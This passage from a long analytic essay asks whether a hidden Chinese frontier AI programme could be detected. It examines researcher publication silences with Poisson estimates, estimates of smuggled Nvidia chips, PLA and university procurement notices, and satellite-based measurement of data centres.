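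Moscow did nothing with the report at first. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* attributes this to the German army's advance on Moscow and to Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, who suspected that the spies' information was a trap. Beria thought the British might be luring the Soviet Union into an expensive dead end, according to History Today's *Radioactive Leak*. Stalin ordered a study of the uranium bomb on 28 September 1942, after news of German work had arrived by another route. He made it a crash programme only after Hiroshima.

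Flerov may still have had some influence, because he also wrote to other people. Dyakov (2013), in a history of the Ioffe Institute, writes that one letter reached Sergei Kaftanov, who oversaw science for the wartime government and had visited the Berlin laboratory where chemists discovered fission. Flerov's inference could also have helped Moscow check whether Britain had forged the reports its spies obtained, because Britain could hardly have faked the absence of papers from American journals. There is no sign that Beria made this comparison.

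### Two silences with other causes

The fission papers had disappeared by the middle of 1940 without any government ordering it. Weart describes in *Scientists with a secret* how the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began asking colleagues in early 1939 to hold back results that might help Hitler. The leading French team published anyway, partly because it expected rivals to publish first, and physicists' self-censorship did not become fairly complete until more than a year later. Britain did not decide to build a bomb until late summer 1941, so a Soviet reader who drew Flerov's conclusion in the autumn of 1940 would have been about a year too early.

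Soviet papers stopped as well. In 1941 two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, submitted a journal article with a sound estimate of how much uranium a bomb needs. The war interrupted publication, and the article did not appear until 1983. Most of their colleagues had moved to other war work. An American who looked for Soviet fission papers in 1942 could have reasoned as Flerov did and wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had a large bomb project.

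Flerov had two advantages over someone studying Chinese AI today. Nearly all important American physics papers went through one journal, the *Physical Review*, so he had little to read, and he knew the subject well enough to see what was missing. By March 1939 physicists had reported in print that a splitting uranium atom releases two or three neutrons, and that one rare form of uranium does the splitting. The obvious next questions were whether a reactor would work and how much of the rare uranium a bomb would need. Physicists abroad had answered both by the spring of 1940 but published neither answer. A specialist in AI can look for missing next steps in the same way, but a method that a computer can run helps when there are thousands of conferences and journals to search.

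### Counting silent authors

One such method follows named people. Suppose analysts track 200 leading Chinese AI researchers who publish an average of four papers a year each. These numbers, like the others in the examples below, are illustrative. If papers appear at random, the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counting random events, gives the chance that one researcher publishes nothing in a year:

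e^(−4) ≈ 0.018

In an ordinary year, about four out of 200 researchers would publish nothing. Ten or more would publish nothing in fewer than one year in 200. If 20 researchers join a secret project and stop publishing, about three of the other 180 will also publish nothing by chance, for a total of about 23.

| What happens | Researchers who publish nothing | Papers, counted once for each author |
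|---|---|---|
| Nobody leaves | 4 | 800 |
| 20 join a secret project | 23 | 720 |
| 20 join a secret project, and the rest write 11% more | 22 | 800 |
| 20 join companies that do not publish | 23 | 720 |
| 20 join a secret project, and 20 others join such companies | 43 | 640 |

Tracking names works much better than counting papers. If the remaining researchers write 11 per cent more, which is likely enough in a growing field, they make up for the 80 lost papers and the total stays at 800. Tracking names would still identify the 22 researchers who stopped publishing. In a count of all Chinese AI papers, a loss of 80 would be far too small to notice even if nothing offset it.

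But the same 23 researchers would also stop publishing if the 20 had joined companies that don't publish. The count shows that something other than chance is responsible, but not what it is. Knowing how many researchers usually move to such companies would help only if the number were steady from year to year. If ten move one year and 30 the next, an extra 20 could easily go unnoticed.

The method also works only if the authors publish often. If the 200 averaged one paper a year, about 74 would publish nothing in a given year by chance, and the secret project would raise that to 86. The count normally varies by about seven in either direction, so an analyst couldn't be confident that anything had changed. CSET's team also had trouble matching names, and an author who starts publishing under an unmatched spelling would appear to have stopped.

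Publication delays would make a secret project hard to detect in its first year. Suppose that half of each departing researcher's usual papers for that year are already with a journal. Each then has an e^(−2), or 14 per cent, chance of publishing nothing, and the analyst counts only about six researchers without papers in total. That many would occur by chance about one year in six. A secret project could therefore be well into its second year before the lack of papers became obvious.

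A careful state could also tell each member of the project to publish one minor paper a year. Analysts could respond by counting everyone with no more than one paper. About 18 of the 200 would meet that test by chance, and about 36 would if the project were under way, so the change would still be clear. But nearly half of those 36 would have nothing to do with the project, and analysts would not know which ones.

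### Why companies stop publishing

American companies now publish little about how they build their best models. In 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture, training recipe and data in detail, and in 2022 Google published measurements of how a model's abilities depend on its compute, data and design. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and data. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues call current public disclosure about the science of AI development "minimal". They add that the vast majority of the information they would like companies to disclose is not required by law.

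Outsiders whom the companies invite to assess their risks also struggle to learn much. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, an evaluator at METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, describes preparing a report on whether companies could lose control of their systems. Each question had to have an obvious connection to that risk, so the team couldn't just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact what they had shared. For months only a small group inside METR could see and discuss everything. In a related exercise, one employee spent three weeks hiding from his manager how the work was going.

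In 2023 OpenAI was selling access to a model while withholding its details. An analyst in Beijing who applied Flerov's reasoning would have wrongly suspected a secret programme. Companies with competitors normally keep quiet about their methods, and Chinese companies have competitors too. This silence also hides less from rivals than from the public. Fist and colleagues want general technical facts published, but think that most or all of the leading companies in both countries already understand them.

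### A silence nobody could count

Events in late 2026 showed that a company can also hide its most dangerous results while publishing others on the same subject. On 28 July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) detailed two new attacks that its researchers had found with the Mythos Preview model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other worked on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

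On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. This time they restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They had consulted the American government closely on what to disclose and when.

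*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies and the government had been discussing the problem in private since the summer. At least three companies and two government bodies kept the secret for months, yet anyone counting Anthropic's cryptography papers that autumn would have thought the company unusually open. VandeHei also reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause the work, though it is unclear whether all of them did. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks and protects codes for the American government, has since disputed reports that it asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

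VandeHei reports that the same administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models and has kept much of this oversight quiet. Official delays like those in ChinaTalk's staged release therefore already happen in the United States.

After their discovery, the companies moved up the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027, a change others could have noticed. A government that had secretly found such a weakness would also want to protect its banks and ministries, and a sudden rush to replace their encryption would be hard to hide. If China had begun such a rush in October 2026, it would have been a much better clue than a missing paper. It would be a poor clue now, because the NSA has publicly told everyone to hurry.

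### What has changed in China

Chinese laboratories mostly became more open in 2025. Baidu, which had long defended closed models, published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 family in June, and Moonshot AI published those of Kimi K2 in July. In September DeepSeek described R1's training in a peer-reviewed paper in *Nature*. Alibaba was a partial exception, because it published the weights of many models but only sold access to its largest, Qwen3-Max.

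Companies continued to release strong open models through 2026, but the export registration plan, MiniMax's restricted version of M4 and DeepSeek's new release policy show that officials and companies are becoming more selective about releases. So if a leading Chinese company withheld its next model's weights, that would be weaker evidence of a secret programme than it would have been a year earlier.

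Outsiders can use published weights to measure what a model does, and papers to learn how the company trained it and who did the work. A company could keep publishing weights while its papers became vaguer, or keep publishing detailed papers while withholding the weights. DeepSeek's papers on V3 and R1 are especially useful for tracking people because they list the whole team and mark anyone who has left with an asterisk, though they don't include where those people went.

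### Papers that foreigners cannot reach

Chinese publications can seem to stop because foreigners have lost access to them. The China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI) runs the country's best-known academic database. In March 2023 it told universities abroad that from 1 April it would suspend their access to some collections, including dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. It cited Chinese rules on sending data abroad. Dissertations are particularly useful to analysts because they often name the student's supervisor, laboratory and grants.

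The example of the 200 researchers shows how misleading this can be. Suppose nobody leaves, but foreign analysts lose sight of half of each researcher's papers. They now see an average of two a year each, and the number who appear to publish nothing rises from four to

200 × e^(−2) ≈ 27

That is more than the 23 who would stop publishing if 20 of them had joined a secret project. In practice, researchers who publish in English at international conferences would remain visible, while those who publish mainly in Chinese might disappear entirely.

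Analysts can fairly easily check whether papers are missing because they have lost access to them. If papers on crop breeding disappear from the same collection on the same day as the AI papers, the cause is lost access. Analysts can also ask a colleague inside China to run the same search. A secret project would be more likely to remove papers on a few subjects or by a few people and leave the rest of the database alone.

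Outside analysts may have helped bring about the restrictions. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that studies by American think tanks, including CSET, had prompted Beijing to limit foreign access to Chinese data. Some of those studies used public records to trace what the PLA was buying. Analysts therefore risk losing open sources when they publish what they find in them, but if they don't publish, nobody else can check their claims.

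### Papers that hide an absence

AI has also made papers much easier to produce, which makes it harder to notice when researchers stop publishing. AAAI, one of the largest AI conferences, received about 29,000 papers in 2025 for its next meeting, more than twice as many as the year before, and about two thirds came from China. AI did not write all of these, and the field was already growing. But when the total can double in a year for ordinary reasons, nobody looking at it would notice that 80 papers were missing.

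The greater difficulty is that a state could use AI to keep publishing papers under a hidden researcher's name. In 1942 a physicist at a secret laboratory would have had to take time away from the bomb to write a plausible paper about something else. A language model can now draft such a paper in an afternoon. In the earlier example, one minor paper a year was enough to make the count less reliable, and four would make it useless.

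Analysts would then have to check more than the number of papers. A working researcher also gives talks, answers questions about code and supervises students, and other scientists build on the results. Someone whose papers continue while the other activity stops is more suspicious than someone who has stopped publishing, because the papers may be a cover for secret work, which a retired professor would not need. But following 200 people this closely takes far more work than searching a database for their names.

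### Which silences would be worth investigating

Most kinds of silence have an innocent explanation, and analysts can test many of these explanations against other public records.

| What goes quiet | Likely ordinary explanation | What would make it more suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| One leading researcher | Illness, retirement, an administrative post or a company job | Regular co-authors stop within the same few months |
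| A whole team | A company has hired it | The team stays at its university, and its grants and hiring continue |
| One research topic | The problem is solved or no longer fashionable | Foreign groups are still making progress on it |
| A company's open weights | Profit, safety rules or export registration | The company also stops selling new models but keeps expanding |
| Part of a database | New access rules | Only a few subjects or authors disappear |

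A whole team that stops publishing deserves the most attention. If each of ten researchers has a 1.8 per cent chance of publishing nothing in a year, the chance that all ten do so independently is far below one in a trillion, so they must have stopped for a shared reason. The obvious one is that a company hired them, but then the university would normally advertise their old posts, and their grants would end or pass to somebody else. A team that keeps its posts and state funding, takes on new students and still publishes nothing is much harder to explain.

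The timing can also help analysts interpret the silence. A team that stops publishing after years of mediocre results may have run out of ideas or money. If it stops just after finding a much cheaper way to train models, and nobody in China publishes the obvious larger experiment, the silence looks more like what happened to fission research in 1940. It could also be a company protecting a valuable invention, so analysts would still need to find out who now employs the researchers.

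Even then, the team might be doing routine classified work, such as improving a radar. Ten researchers who stop publishing do not amount to a frontier programme, and their silence does not show how much compute they have. Fist and colleagues want American intelligence agencies to devote more effort to the leading researchers and computer systems of Chinese laboratories, and a short list of people who all stopped publishing at once would give those agencies names to ask about first.

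## Whether chip purchases would give a programme away

A team that stops publishing still needs chips to train a large model, and the best ones come from outside China. Nvidia designs most of them and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes them. Other companies build the chips into servers, which customers often buy through a distributor or a cloud company. So each chip passes through several businesses that Beijing doesn't control, and all of them keep records.

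| Step | Typical record | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia designs the chip | Orders and sales to each customer | Nvidia; investors see only totals |
| TSMC makes the chip | Production orders | TSMC and the company that placed the order |
| Supermicro, Gigabyte or another company builds the server | Serial number, processor type, invoice | The server maker; sometimes anyone who looks up the serial number |
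| A distributor or cloud company buys the server | Customs entries, bank payments | Customs officers and banks; subscribers to trade databases see some of it |
| A data centre installs the server | Tenders, loan filings | Chinese officials; sometimes the public |

No one sees the whole chip supply chain. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called it "very complicated" at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Nvidia sells to computer makers, which add other companies' parts and resell the machines. Even a chip factory can lose track of its customers. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) notes that TSMC came under investigation for making chips for the Chinese technology company Huawei.

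Servers are hardest to trace after they reach a country where the buyer may legally own them. CNAS recommended that the American government require a notice whenever a controlled chip is re-exported or changes hands. Without such notices, no official register would show that a server was missing after a smuggler illegally trucked it out of Malaysia.

### Servers traced through loans

Reporters have learned a lot from the last step. The Straits Times' *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026) carries a New York Times investigation that found nearly 400 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui. The reporters read hundreds of pages of filings at China's central bank, in which companies had listed servers as collateral for loans. The filings gave serial numbers but did not mention Nvidia, so the reporters looked up the numbers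 on Supermicro's and Gigabyte's websites to learn which processors were inside.

Most of the servers had H100 or H200 chips, and 28 had chips from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. Of these, only the H200 can legally be exported to China, and many of the filings predate the American decision in December 2025 to allow it. Servers like these usually hold eight chips each, which would make about 3,200 chips. That is more than twice as many as a 90-day training run for DeepSeek-R1 would have needed, though the servers were in three places.

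The reporters could follow this trail because the companies had pledged their servers to banks to borrow money. A ministry paying from its own budget would have no reason to do that.

### How Epoch AI estimates smuggling

Epoch AI estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e had been smuggled by the end of 2025. It combined two methods, one starting from chips that leave legal supply chains and the other from chips on sale in China.

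For the first, Epoch AI listed the cases that prosecutors and journalists had described, which total about 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up nearly 90 per cent of that. In one, prosecutors accuse people tied to Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, or about 141,000 H100e. The other is a shortfall of about 111,000 H100e at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported far more Nvidia chips than Nvidia later counted in Megaspeed's data centres.

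Epoch AI then reduced the total, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and scaled it up to allow for smuggling that nobody detected. In simplified form:

smuggled chips = documented chips that reached China / share of smuggling detected

Suppose that 150,000 of the documented H100e arrived. If investigators detect 25 per cent of smuggling, Epoch AI's central guess, the total is 600,000. If they detect 80 per cent, it is about 190,000, and if they detect 10 per cent, it is 1.5 million. Epoch AI's fuller model gives a median of 530,000. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI based its guess partly on the detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which are about 25 and 33 per cent.

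The second method multiplies the number of Chinese sellers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed roughly 38 to 150 sellers, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. Values near the middle, such as 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each, give 120,000 chips for the year. With an allowance for buyers who bypass these sellers, the median for 2024 and 2025 together is 700,000 H100e. Averaging the results of the two methods gives the overall median of 660,000.

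Other estimates are similar. CNAS put the number smuggled in 2024 at about 140,000 chips, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives 452,000 H100e by the end of 2025. Their agreement is limited evidence that they are accurate, because Epoch AI took much of its second method from CNAS and ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024. The estimates also depend heavily on the latest smuggling case. News of the Supermicro charges alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

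### A visible trade in missing chips

The nearly 300,000 documented H100-equivalents (H100e) are about 45 per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate and 19 per cent of its upper bound. Both sides of the dispute can cite these figures.

Those who think a secret programme would be noticed can point out that chip smuggling was noticed. By mid-2025 six news organisations had independently reported it, and CNAS had found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Smugglers have to find customers, which makes them visible. Epoch AI adds that catching a repeat offender often reveals earlier deals, so one arrest could expose every purchase that a secret programme had made from the same smuggler.

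People who think a programme could be hidden can point to the chips that nobody has traced. The median estimate is about 360,000 H100e, more than twice what training Grok 4 in 90 days would have needed. The real number is probably higher, because some of the documented chips may not have arrived.

The public also learned of the purchases late. Prosecutors say that Supermicro servers worth $510 million went to China in April and May 2025, but they did not announce charges until March 2026. A laboratory could have finished three 90-day training runs in that time. The hold that American officials had already put on shipments to the front company involved shows that they knew before the public did.

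Outsiders noticed the trade but lost track of most of the chips. This would help a secret state buyer, who would look like any other Chinese customer short of compute. A government might prefer to buy from companies that smuggle for profit, because investigators who caught them would have an ordinary commercial explanation for the purchases.

The cost would be harder to hide. At the prices in the Supermicro case, buying the 500,000 H100e in the AI Futures Project's hidden project from the manufacturers would cost about $9 billion. Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times as much, for a total of between $13 billion and $18 billion. A buyer would have to send much of that money abroad, where banks might notice it. The largest known scheme handled $2.5 billion, so a state would need several schemes of that size or a few years to spread out the purchases.

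### What the Nvidia investigations have shown

Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025, according to reporting that Epoch AI quotes. Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the company's sites, leaving some 50,000 unaccounted for. Jensen Huang testified that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 because, during inspections, the company "did not want us to look at some of the boxes" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the count does not show where the missing chips went.

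Huang also told the senators that he believed smugglers were bringing computers with Nvidia chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he had long denied this and had never before acknowledged it publicly. He had known since 2024 that the American government was investigating Megaspeed, and said Nvidia was learning about Megaspeed's possible affiliates from the press. If Nvidia relies on journalists to find out where its chips may have gone, its sales records are unlikely to reveal a secret cluster. The inquiry is continuing, and *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the committee has authorised a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

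Nvidia has developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help locate its chips, and on 30 November it said it would begin requiring overseas buyers to use location-tracking software. This could make future smuggling much easier to spot, but it may not help find chips that smugglers have already moved. A chip in a secret data centre would probably be cut off from the internet and stop reporting, but Nvidia would at least know which customer to ask about it.

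The same scandal has produced the most direct public evidence that the Chinese state helps obtain chips covertly. *China's spy agency made advanced AI chips priority* (2026), an account of New York Times reporting in the Indian newspaper The Hitavada, says that the Ministry of State Security has run a campaign to get around export restrictions for at least two years. The minister, Chen Yixin, set up a working group that helps Chinese companies acquire and smuggle chips and gathers intelligence on the industry. The Times cited serving and former security officials from Asia, the United States and Europe, so foreign agencies had learned of the campaign though it left little public trace.

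American officials also suspect Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, of working with the ministry. Beijing calls the allegation "pure fabrication". The servers in the loan filings belonged to companies linked to her and her family. The intelligence firm Strider Technologies and The New York Times found that about $3.6 billion in Chinese government funding had flowed through companies tied to her family or business associates. Some of it paid for data centres that received Nvidia chips. The research did not establish that the Chinese military had used them.

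All this shows that Beijing is willing to hide how it gets chips. It is weaker evidence of a hidden AI programme, because the reported campaign helps companies, and Beijing would want them to have chips whether or not it had a secret laboratory. Anadolu Ajansı's *NYT* (2026), a Turkish account of the same reporting, adds that in 2023 Xi created a Central Science and Technology Commission, which ranks above the ministries and whose budget and plans are not public. This may matter more, because such a body could pay for a secret programme, if one exists, without publishing a tender.

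### How much compute China has

An analyst could also try to count all the compute available to China and see whether any is missing. ChinaTalk adds up four sources.

| Source | Middle estimate, H100e | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sellers' financial reports |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | Indictments and journalism |
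| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Company reports |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | Known data centres and tenders |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

Epoch AI's figures imply a total of about 1.9 million H100e, nearly a million lower than ChinaTalk's, because Epoch AI leaves out chips rented abroad. The two estimates of chips inside China are close, since ChinaTalk's first three rows add up to 1.8 million.

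A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. One H100 runs at about a petaflop in training, so that is about 1.6 million H100e, close to both estimates for chips inside China. If officials counted operations at a lower precision, at which an H100 is about twice as fast, the figure would be about 800,000 H100e.

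Totals in H100e also leave out differences between chips. China legally bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20, a chip with reduced computing speed but plenty of memory. These count as only 224,000 H100e, but an H20 may be better than an H100 at running finished models, according to ChinaTalk. A state that wanted to run thousands of copies of a model could find its H20s more useful than the H100e total suggests.

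Corvino, in a companion article also called *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, instead added up what Chinese companies and agencies would need. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* reports that the two approaches converged on roughly 2.5 to 2.8 million H100e. In principle, this comparison could expose a secret programme, because if China had far more chips than its known uses required, something else would be using the rest.

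Estimates of China's chip supply and use are much too rough to reveal a secret programme. The supply estimate has a range of 3 million H100e, six times the size of the AI Futures Project's hidden project. Corvino is also unsure how much compute Chinese businesses and surveillance systems use. He says he may have missed some uses entirely, and a secret programme would be among them.

Scarcity may be a better clue, because a hidden stock of 500,000 H100e would be more than a quarter of the compute inside China. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* describes shortages that are holding back Chinese companies, and cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry. Companies this short of chips would have reason to complain if the state took that much of the supply, and their engineers talk to foreign visitors. The shortage itself is not evidence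 of a secret stock, because export controls already explain it.

### Chips made in China

A state that made its own chips could avoid foreign sellers, customs offices and banks. Huawei's Ascend chips account for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100 equivalents that ChinaTalk attributes to Chinese companies. Most of the smaller producers publish some sales figures, and those preparing to list on a stock exchange will have to publish more. But a company could leave deliveries to a secret customer out of its reports if the government told it to.

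Outsiders can estimate how many chips Chinese factories could make. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. A wafer is a silicon disc that a factory cuts into many chips. SemiAnalysis adds that Huawei is building its own factories, and that export controls do not cover all of them. Such forecasts give a rough upper limit on production but cannot show who receives the chips.

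Finished chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacks of fast memory beside the processor. Epoch AI regards this memory as Huawei's main constraint now. It estimates a 73-fold American advantage in usable supply in 2026, falling to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows. By then the weaker performance of each chip will start to limit Huawei more than memory does.

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculates that Huawei would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 even if it made two million chips, a very generous assumption. But two million of Huawei's better chips would still equal about 1.5 million H100e at ChinaTalk's conversion rate. A secret programme could then reach 500,000 H100e by taking a third of one year's output, although China's companies would have noticeably fewer chips.

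Chip purchases will therefore probably become a less reliable sign of a secret programme. In 2026 China would still find it hard to run a large programme without foreign chips, but if Chinese memory production grows as Epoch AI expects, a programme begun in 2028 might need far fewer of them.

### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies also rent American chips in other countries, mostly in South-East Asia. This is generally legal, and the chips stay outside China. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese customers, and none would say. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that China rents between 670,000 and 9 million H100e, though the true figure is probably near the low end.

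ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use these chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. One reader objected, rightly, that these delays should not matter much. During training, the heavy traffic is between chips in the same building, and the developers only need to send in data and instructions. The reader thought Chinese limits on exporting user data were a bigger obstacle.

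Renting chips would still be an odd choice for a secret state programme. The provider would know how many chips the customer used and when, and might be able to copy the model. The American government could also order an American provider to cut the customer off. Renting through a front company would suit a short project better than one the state relied on for years.

### What universities buy

Chinese public bodies advertise many of their purchases, including some that break American rules. C4ADS (2026), a Washington organisation that investigates illicit networks, found that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also used trade data to identify 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million, to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia.

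C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* explains why the chips are hard to spot in purchasing records. Buyers often include them in large orders for many different products, and the sellers are often regional companies with no licence to sell Nvidia goods. A state telecommunications institute bought four A100 chips for a communications management system. Shanghai Maritime University asked for two restricted chips and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely.

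In November, Baptista (2026) reported on another such buyer for Reuters in *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*. The buyer was Northwestern Polytechnical University, which researches missiles and military aircraft, according to TradingView's *Chinese university on US blacklist bought Nvidia H200 AI chips* (2026). The university paid a local supplier $123,000 for two chips, and had signed five contracts that year to rent more computing power. CNN found that at least six blacklisted universities had reported buying restricted chips, as quoted in Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026).

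These purchases are tiny. Even Epoch AI's lowest estimate of smuggling is about 5,000 times larger than the 56 chips that C4ADS found, and the 50 shipments are worth about 0.5 per cent of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem. Public tenders are good evidence that a restricted buyer can get chips, but they are a poor guide to the number.

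### What the PLA asks for

The Chinese military also advertises for advanced American hardware. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an article by McFaul and Bresnick for CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, draws on thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the PLA published over three years. In hundreds of them, the PLA asked for such hardware.

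| Date | What a PLA unit requested | Stated use |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 10 million core hours on a supercomputer with Nvidia V100 or A100 chips | Not described |
| March 2025 | A cyber training system that works with DeepSeek and other large models | "Intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" |
| May 2025 | 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Modelling electromagnetic and infrared signatures with DeepSeek and Alibaba models |
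| July 2025 | A server with Nvidia H20 chips | A simulated "demonstration and verification system" |
| August 2025 | A system using a DeepSeek model | Translation, flight path analysis and comparing images |

Sixteen H100s would need about 20 years to train DeepSeek-R1, so the laboratory that asked for them clearly meant to run or adapt an existing model. The other requests fit the same pattern. McFaul and Bresnick conclude that, to their knowledge, leading commercial laboratories, not the government, are developing China's most capable models. The documents offer limited support for this, since a military with a better model of its own would have less reason to order systems built on DeepSeek.

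The small orders are also slight evidence against a large military cluster with spare capacity. If the PLA had one, a research laboratory might not need to try to buy sixteen chips, and another unit might not need to rent time on V100s, which date from 2017. But a secret cluster would probably be closed to ordinary units, and their officers might not know it existed.

The PLA probably publishes such notices because it increasingly buys civilian technology, such as DJI drones and iFlytek software, from companies outside the traditional defence industry. A unit that doesn't know which company can build what it needs has to advertise, and open bidding also makes it harder for an officer to overpay a friend. The notices have to include enough technical detail for companies to bid, which makes them useful to foreign analysts.

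Neither reason applies to a secret frontier programme. Only a few Chinese companies could build one, and the state could approach them privately. McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot tell from their documents how widely the PLA uses American chips, and that the documents offer only a limited view of its offensive cyber capabilities. A tender also shows only what a unit wanted, which the supplier may never have delivered. Notices would probably omit the largest clusters, the most sensitive targets and anything the PLA took directly from a company, so a search of them could find hundreds of small projects and miss the most important one.

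## Whether buildings, electricity and staff would give it away

A state that buys its chips in secret still has to house them, power them and hire people to keep them running. Half a million chips need about as much electricity as a large city.

### Measuring a data centre from above

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its analysts build their catalogue of AI data centres. They usually hear of a site from the news, a company or an existing database. They then buy satellite images and look for three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory:

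- **cooling equipment**, which appears as rectangular units with fans on top, on the roof or beside the building
- **backup generators**, usually in a neat row along one side
- **a substation**, which connects the site to the grid and in China often has a building of its own

Cooling is the best clue to size, because nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. The analysts count the units, measure their fans and compare them with the specifications of hundreds of commercial products to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. They then calculate the electricity that the computers use, known as IT power:

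IT power = (capacity of one cooling unit × number of units) / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). An estimate based on the water flow listed in a permit was almost exactly the same.

Most estimates are less accurate than that. According to the product specifications, the true cooling capacity could be double or half the estimate. Errors have been smaller in practice, and Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Analysts can also misidentify equipment. They once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Some Amazon buildings that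 can hold tens of thousands of chips have no obvious fans outside.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tests the use of satellite images on two sites. For xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Epoch AI calculated a capacity of 200 to 500 MW, and the published capacity was 300 MW. At Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, the developer announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. Images from that month show unfinished foundations, and the frame was still incomplete in August. Images are therefore a good check on a builder's claims, but they are much worse at showing what is inside. The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that the number and type of chips are hard to determine from images.

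The method also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia from the clearing of the land in October 2023. Analysts judged that the first building was running in June 2025 because moving fan blades had left coloured streaks in the image. Later they used cars parked outside and water vapour above the cooling towers as evidence. By August 2026 they estimated that the site had 170 MW of IT power and compute equivalent to 81,000 H100s, about a twentieth of the compute at the largest American site.

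### Finding a site that nobody has announced

Huawei held an official ceremony at Horinger, so analysts knew where to look. The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite images poorly suited to finding unknown data centres, because even a very large one can look like any other industrial building. Epoch AI warns that it may miss sites below 100 MW, which together could provide a lot of compute.

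Epoch AI's public catalogue covered 15 per cent of the world's AI compute in November 2025, the figure quoted earlier, and an estimated 46 per cent (range 30 to 79 per cent) by 3 December 2026. But China is badly under-represented. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a map based on Epoch AI's data, notes that only three of 86 sites were Chinese. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) cites a Chinese research institute's count of more than 250 AI data centres built or announced by mid-2024.

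Most of the sites missing from the catalogue are not secret. The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026) describes cranes and half-built data centres all over Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia. A secret site would be harder to pick out there, because it would be one more big building with fans and generators.

An intelligence agency could do much better than a small research group. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect sites of 10,000 H100e, which draw about 10 MW, a tenth of the size at which Epoch AI's coverage becomes patchy. Their estimate is of what a thorough search could recognise, while Epoch AI's coverage is limited by its staff's time and leads. Better sensors may also help. In March 2026 the company SatVu launched a satellite that maps heat at a resolution of 3.5 metres, enough to pick out a warm roof or a row of chillers.

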